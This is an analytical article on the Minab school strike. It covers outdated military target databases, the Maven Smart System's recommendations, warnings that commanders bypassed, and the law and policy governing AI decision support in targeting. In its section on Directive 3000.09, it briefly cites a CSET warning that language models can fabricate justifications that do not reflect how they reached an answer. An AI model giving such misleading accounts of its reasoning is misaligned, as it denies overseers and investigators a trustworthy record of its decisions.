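The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency runs the official target database, known as MIDB. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that an automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. US forces in Syria also used outdated target data in the mid-2010s, some of it 10 or 20 years old.

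In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to MIDB, and the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. It is unclear how explicit the analyst was. The Decoder's headline refers to a note identifying the site as a school, while the article mentions only "changes". A note about a new wall, for example, would have been much easier to overlook than one identifying a school.

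Accounts also differ on what the old label was. Bloomberg's sources said that military records listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Newser, citing the Washington Post, reported that the records listed the building as a factory and that someone may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. Either label would have kept the building on the list, but the accounts suggest different mistakes. Updating the records would correct an out-of-date entry, but someone could still confuse two sites.

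Commanders had reason to doubt the target list. Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, summarises a CNN report in which three sources said senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's own software for developing targets. Two of CNN's sources told Cohen that commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Reed describes the messages as being about the list in general, so an officer would still have had to find out which entries were wrong.

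Officers at Central Command then set the coordinates using the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated data, according to The New York Times. Bloomberg's sources said the Maven Smart System included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much.

If both the CNN and Bloomberg accounts are right, some staff accepted Maven's recommendations too readily, while senior commanders dismissed another program's automatic warnings, which turned out to be justified. Training people to be more sceptical of computers would help with the first mistake but could make the second worse.

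### Human error, AI error or both

Many critics blamed AI in the first days after the strike. Albergotti (2026) disagreed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor article published on 18 March. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add what they knew to the database. These sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare far more images and documents than people can. Klare quotes officials who also told The New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology.

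Bloomberg's September investigation attributed a larger role to AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources were people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They described outdated records and too much confidence in Maven, and said that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence to staff cuts and to decisions about their team's role. It did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

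Both accounts start with an error in human-made records, but they differ on whether Maven made that error more likely to lead to a strike. The answer depends partly on what "recommended" means. Maven might have identified the building from new data, or it might have moved an existing entry up a list. The second is more likely, because the building was already recorded as a military site. If so, the recommendation was not independent evidence that the record was correct.

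Albergotti's sources may be right that AI could have spotted the school, but their description of the review process suggests why it did not. People review planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a further check by computer vision software, which compares old and new satellite images for changes. The software best suited to finding the new walls would therefore run only if a person was already suspicious. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested the check in this case.

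A third explanation is that AI amplified an existing weakness. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI systems change the conditions in which officers and lawyers exercise judgement, even if AI did not create the faulty intelligence. Bloomberg's report gives one example of how this could work. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours on lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut the work to minutes. Some of those hours went on copying data between systems, but they also gave people time to look at each entry.

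This explanation fits the published evidence best, but it is hard to test because that requires knowing whether the school would have been attacked without Maven. The blog post *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, by dolos, suggests that the building was probably in a years-old contingency plan for war with Iran. This is a reasonable guess. If it is right, officers using older tools could easily have attacked the same building on the same morning. They had also reviewed it several times before, at a slower pace, without correcting the label.

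Bloomberg's sources probably knew more about this target than Albergotti's did. Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike, and some were former officials describing how targeting usually works. Bloomberg's had taken part in the review and spoke months later. But nearly all the sources are anonymous, and some may have had reasons to protect either Maven or the people who used it. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is compatible with every explanation above, since a person can approve a target after hardly looking at it.

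### The unpublished review

The Pentagon has records and interviews that could settle some of these disputes. An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation, and Cohen reports that the findings reached the command in April. A US official told CNN that the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

Cohen's sources also said that the military had skipped a standard step. Analysts normally assess the damage from a notable strike in three stages. The military completed the first two, which establish such things as whether the weapon hit its intended target, within a week. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually examines all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence, but nobody had ordered that stage by early July. The US official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace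 it, while one of CNN's sources said that both could have happened at once. According to the sources, Central Command also shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although those findings might have helped others avoid similar mistakes while the bombing continued.

*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress were calling for the findings of the investigation to be published. Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". According to EconoTimes, Representative Jason Crow asked in October for a publication date by the 26th, and Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a date.

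Without the review, outsiders do not know whether Maven displayed the age of the intelligence, a confidence score or the warning about old data beside the recommendation, or only a name and a location. They also do not know how long anyone looked at the entry, who approved it, or whether the site was in the war plan before Maven processed it. Investigators could test Maven's part in the error by running the February version of the software twice on the same data, once with the old label and once with the building marked as a school. If the recommendation disappeared the second time, it had depended on the label.

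Even a complete account of the Minab strike would not show how accurate Maven is in general. If officers and software correctly identify 99.9% of targets, a list of 1,000 will still contain one mistake on average. The strike could have come from a process that rarely made mistakes, or from one that made many that nobody has investigated. One case can show that particular safeguards failed together, but estimating how often they fail would require checking a random sample of the other targets, including those where nobody reported harm.

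### What might have stopped it

Newer satellite images, the most obvious remedy, might not have been enough to prevent the strike. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. If the dates for the wall and the play area are right, both were there by then. The old images may have been too blurred to show them, or an analyst may have seen them without realising what they meant. A new image would have helped most if someone had compared it with one from before 2015 and asked why a naval building needed its own wall and entrance.

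The Los Angeles Times found that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Linking the databases would have given the 2019 note a chance to reach the people who built the target list. But if the note had appeared as one more comment in a long record, staff who had already reviewed the building without correcting its label might still have overlooked it. To stop the strike, the conflict between the note and the label would have had to block the target until someone resolved it.

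A search of public sources looks more promising because it would not have relied on the military's own records. Albergotti mentions a Reuters finding that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times suggested an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch.

Such a check could be useful even if most of its flags were wrong. Suppose five of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian buildings. The software flags four of them, along with 5% of the military sites, or about 50. Only four of the 54 flags are right, but if each takes an analyst an hour to examine, seven analysts could finish in one eight-hour shift. The software would still miss the fifth building, perhaps because it was in no public listing, so this check could not replace the other checks.

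More reviewers would have helped if they had looked at different evidence. Albergotti points out that a reviewer with only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it. The civilian-harm specialists might have approached the site differently, since their job is to look for civilians. A former Pentagon official told TribLive that the military's no-strike list of places forces should not attack was known to be out of date, and that work on updating it stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. A Central Command spokesman denied reports that the command had only one person assigned to this work, but did not say how many it had.

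The military also had a procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but it was optional. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether the review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected profession that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Requiring vetting would not have achieved much without enough trained people to do it.

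Commanders probably had more time to check targets than the rush suggested. Suppose half of 1,000 targets rested on old intelligence, and re-checking each took an analyst two hours. That is 1,000 hours of work, or one week for 25 people. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and the target in Minab was a fixed building that had stood for years. If surprise ruled out any delay, commanders could have struck the checked targets first and left the rest until later. For fixed buildings, they could have set a pace that people could keep up with, even though former officials told O'Connor that people may be unable to keep up with AI-supported targeting.

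Acting on the warnings would have required the least new technology of these measures. It would have prompted someone to look at the site again, though that person would still have needed to check sources other than MIDB.

### Changes to Maven after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before a strike.

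These changes match the reported failures well. A version of Maven that compared the label in Minab with online listings and the play area would have had a good chance of flagging it. But Bloomberg does not report what share of wrong labels the new version catches or how many false flags it produces. Central Command could measure both by taking a few hundred sites whose use it has confirmed, giving some of the schools and clinics an outdated military label, and counting how many wrong and correct labels Maven flags.

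Maven still cannot correct the official database. If it flags a school that MIDB lists as a naval building, an analyst has to get the entry changed. Until then, the old label will reach other software that reads MIDB, as well as planners who do not use Maven. The correction could also get lost, as the 2019 note did, if staff record it in Maven and nobody copies it to MIDB.

Officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, and that commanders still decide whether to strike. This prevents the software from wrongly deleting a real missile site, but it also lets commanders ignore its flags. Before the strike, commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence. The new flags will offer more protection if a target cannot go forward until a named officer has examined the discrepancy and recorded why the old label is still right.

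## What law and military policy require of machine-assisted judgement

The law of armed conflict places its duties on people, whatever software they use. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The duty therefore covers the staff who build a target list as well as the commander who approves it. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

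These precautions serve the principle of distinction, which allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. In case of doubt, the Protocol treats a person as a civilian and presumes that a school or a house has no military use. The Protocol doesn't specify how much doubt triggers these rules, and a model's score alone can't settle whether there is enough, especially where real targets are rare.

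The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists verification and precautions among the customary rules, which bind states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The United States disputes parts of that list but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

### More checking or more targets

Many governments define "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military ones, so the standard rises as tools improve. Now that Maven can help analysts work out whether a building is civilian, a staff that struck a fixed site without checking would struggle to argue that the check was impracticable.

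The same software also lets a staff propose more targets. Suppose a cell has 40 hours of analysts' time a day and prepares ten targets, with three hours to gather information on each and one hour to check it. If software takes over the gathering, the cell can check ten targets for four hours each, or 40 targets for one hour each.

A commander could defend the second choice by pointing out that each target gets as much checking as before. But Article 57 applies to each attack, and four hours of checking had become possible. The cell ran short of time only because it chose to list more targets. This objection is strong for buildings selected before a war begins, but weaker for missile launchers about to fire, because then the enemy sets the deadline. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the problem of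 speed at a hearing in Washington in September.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) find broad agreement that people may rely on automated tools, within limits, when they apply the legal rules on targeting. Those limits remain unsettled. The law requires a judgement about a particular building at a particular time, but a model gives a probability based on other buildings at other times.

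### Who answers for wrong data

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when everyone involved acted in good faith. Criminal responsibility is narrower, because a prosecutor generally has to show that the accused meant to attack civilians or, before some courts, acted recklessly. Judges look at the information the accused had at the time.

The closest precedent is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. Intelligence officers had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors did not show its correct location. In 2000, a committee set up by the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that the aircrew was not responsible for receiving the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for wrong information from another agency.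 The United States paid China compensation, and the CIA dismissed one officer.

The same reasoning would excuse many people who rely on AI. The commander trusts the staff, the staff trusts the software, and the software repeats an old record. That reasoning is a weaker excuse for anyone who received a warning and ignored it, as CNN's sources say senior commanders did before the strike in Minab. The committee also wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence. On that view, some responsibility falls on whoever left the target database out of date.

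Blanchard and Bruun identify two further obstacles to accountability. Developers, data managers and users all shape a system's output, so each can blame the others. It may also be impossible to reconstruct why the system produced that output. Decision support can introduce both problems well before anyone proposes an attack.

### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the directive does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, generate targets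 or rank courses of action. A recognition model that is covered when it steers a weapon can therefore fall outside the directive when it is used to compile a target list.

This gap is only in the directive, and the law of war still applies to the people who use the list. But the directive triggers a special review of the technology. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would amend it to require one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, the system would have to log its reasoning, and lawyers would have to review the system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want purchasing standards, more research into security and reliability, and training for commanders and technicians as well as operators.

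Naming one person responsible for checking would take little effort and would make it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else had checked. Reviewing every target at every stage would take much more work, and it is hard to reconcile with the Army's ambition of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Probasco, Toner and colleagues warn in the CSET report *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) that language models can fabricate justifications, so the reasoning a model gives may not be how it reached its answer. A log of the data the model received and what the officer did next would be more dependable evidence.

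Congress has started to fill part of the gap. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*), though many aim to speed up adoption. Section 1533 sets up a team to write mandatory assessment requirements for the department's AI models, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied on the bill. The level of scrutiny will depend on the risk of each use. Because the requirements apply to models generally, they could cover decision support, but only if officials class the ranking of targets as high-risk.

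The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 would write the 2023 review process into law. The draft would also require systems to let people supervise and stop them, provide a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would create a repository of failures and near misses. A fail-safe would add little to a program that only ranks buildings, because the user can already close it. The records would matter much more, provided that the final text covers such programs.

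The draft assigns testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. It was still a draft on 15 October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) wrote in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the full House had passed its version but the Senate's had passed only in committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust limits.

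### Limits set by a supplier

A company can also try to restrict what an armed force does with its model. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks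 the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Neither of Anthropic's two limits would necessarily have prevented Claude from being used to help prepare target lists that a person approves. Even if Anthropic had secured all the terms it wanted, those terms, like Directive 3000.09, would not have restricted most decision support.

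### Whether decision support needs its own international rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and since 2016 they have done so in a UN group of experts in Geneva. Decision support had no such forum when Blanchard and Bruun compared three ways to deal with it in June 2025.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to the talks on autonomous weapons | Delegates already know the problems of human control | The talks avoid focusing on AI as a technology, and would cover either a narrow part of decision support or far too much |
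| Start a separate process | Room for surveillance, data and uses beyond targeting | Years of work on scope and expertise, and a risk of contradictory rules |
| Rely on general work on military AI | Flexible | Results too general to deal with particular risks |

They recommend that governments consider a separate process but conclude that the similarities and differences could justify any of the three options. Unlike the other two, a separate process could address the questions of human rights law that arise when a system that scores a whole population needs data on that population. The weapons talks have largely left these questions aside.

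International work on military AI in general already includes UN General Assembly discussions and a series of summits on responsible use. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has more than 50 endorsers. It covers military AI broadly, including decision support, and calls for training that reduces automation bias. But it isn't binding, and it gives outsiders no test for whether a government has complied.

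The ICRC's narrower proposal concerns Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. It is unclear whether software that only gives advice counts. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC wants reviews to cover decision support that is built into weapon platforms or influences how forces use weapons. It has also warned that such systems can weaken the judgements about context and values that the law requires people to make. A review of Maven under this proposal would have to examine how staff use it, because reviewing the code alone would reveal little about 20-second approvals.

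Opponents of new rules argue that existing law already binds everyone who makes these decisions. An officer who attacks a school without making feasible checks breaks the same rule whether the bad information came from the AI system Maven or a paper map. They also argue that new rules would have to define decision support, a term specialists still dispute, and might discourage tools that could find civilians whom people miss. States that ignore the current law would probably ignore new rules too.

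This is a good argument against a new duty to verify targets, but it is less persuasive against rules on testing and records. The present law requires feasible checks but does not explicitly require a headquarters to save the screen an officer saw or the warnings that appeared on it. Without these records, neither investigators nor the commander can tell whether anyone complied. Governments could require them in their own regulations without waiting for a treaty.

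### Nuclear warning and advice

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise also covers warning and advice. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, repeated the promise, but the version that states endorsed from November onwards omitted it. When Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control in November 2024, they referred only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join the 2022 promise or the 2024 agreement.

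Even the broader promise still allows AI in warning systems. If a model filtered satellite data and an officer read the result, a government could say that a person was involved. None of these commitments guarantees a separate view of the sensor readings, which is what helped officers most in the false alarms of June 1980.

The Senate committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, *S. 4656* (2026), would also ban AI in targeting nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association, but the committee did not adopt that part. Under the committee's text, a language model could still summarise a missile warning or recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order.

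### CSET's safeguards for commanders

Probasco and colleagues propose five safeguards that depend more on people and organisations than on better software. Commanders could start introducing most of them under existing law.

| Safeguard | What it would take in practice |
|---|---|
| Set criteria for when and where staff may use the system | A written rule for stopping or restricting it, tied to measured accuracy in those conditions |
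| Train and qualify operators | Lessons on typical errors, supervised practice, and an exam for those who work on lethal operations |
| Certify units continuously | Fresh cases with known answers, logs of advice and decisions, and a new test when the model or the setting changes |
| Appoint a responsible AI officer | A person with time, technical help, access to the logs and a way to report above the commander |
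| Record incidents and harm | A short form, a central collection that other units can search, and protection for people who report their own mistakes |

Probasco and colleagues point to the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun that can fire by itself. Crews put it in that mode only under strict conditions. A division could set a similar rule for vehicle labels in fog, once someone had measured how accurate the labels are in fog.

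A two-day course for all 100,000 Maven users would take 200,000 working days, which is a good reason to reserve the hardest exams for people who handle targets. The evidence that training reduces over-reliance is still only indirect, so an army should test whether its courses have that effect, in addition to examining its students.

Certification needs more cases than a unit might expect. Suppose a detector used to be right 90% of the time and may have slipped to 80%. If a unit tested it on 50 newly checked cases and set the pass mark at 85%, it would wrongly fail the detector about 12% of the time if accuracy had not changed, and wrongly pass it about 19% of the time if accuracy had fallen. With 200 cases, both error rates drop to 2 or 3%. A unit near a quiet border might need weeks to collect that many, and by then developers may have changed the model.

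Armed forces already appoint weapons safety officers, and the UK Ministry of Defence has Responsible AI Senior Officers, who wrote its report *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). But such officers may lack independence. An officer whose promotion depends on a commander who wants more targets may hesitate to recommend switching off the system that supplies them.

Incident records are the cheapest of the five measures and help with the rest, since they show trainers and testers which mistakes recur. Probasco and colleagues want the military to publish some of them, partly so that other countries can recognise a malfunction. For example, if the division sent its reserve battalion towards the border because of faulty software, the neighbouring country would be more likely to believe the army's explanation if the army had admitted such faults before.
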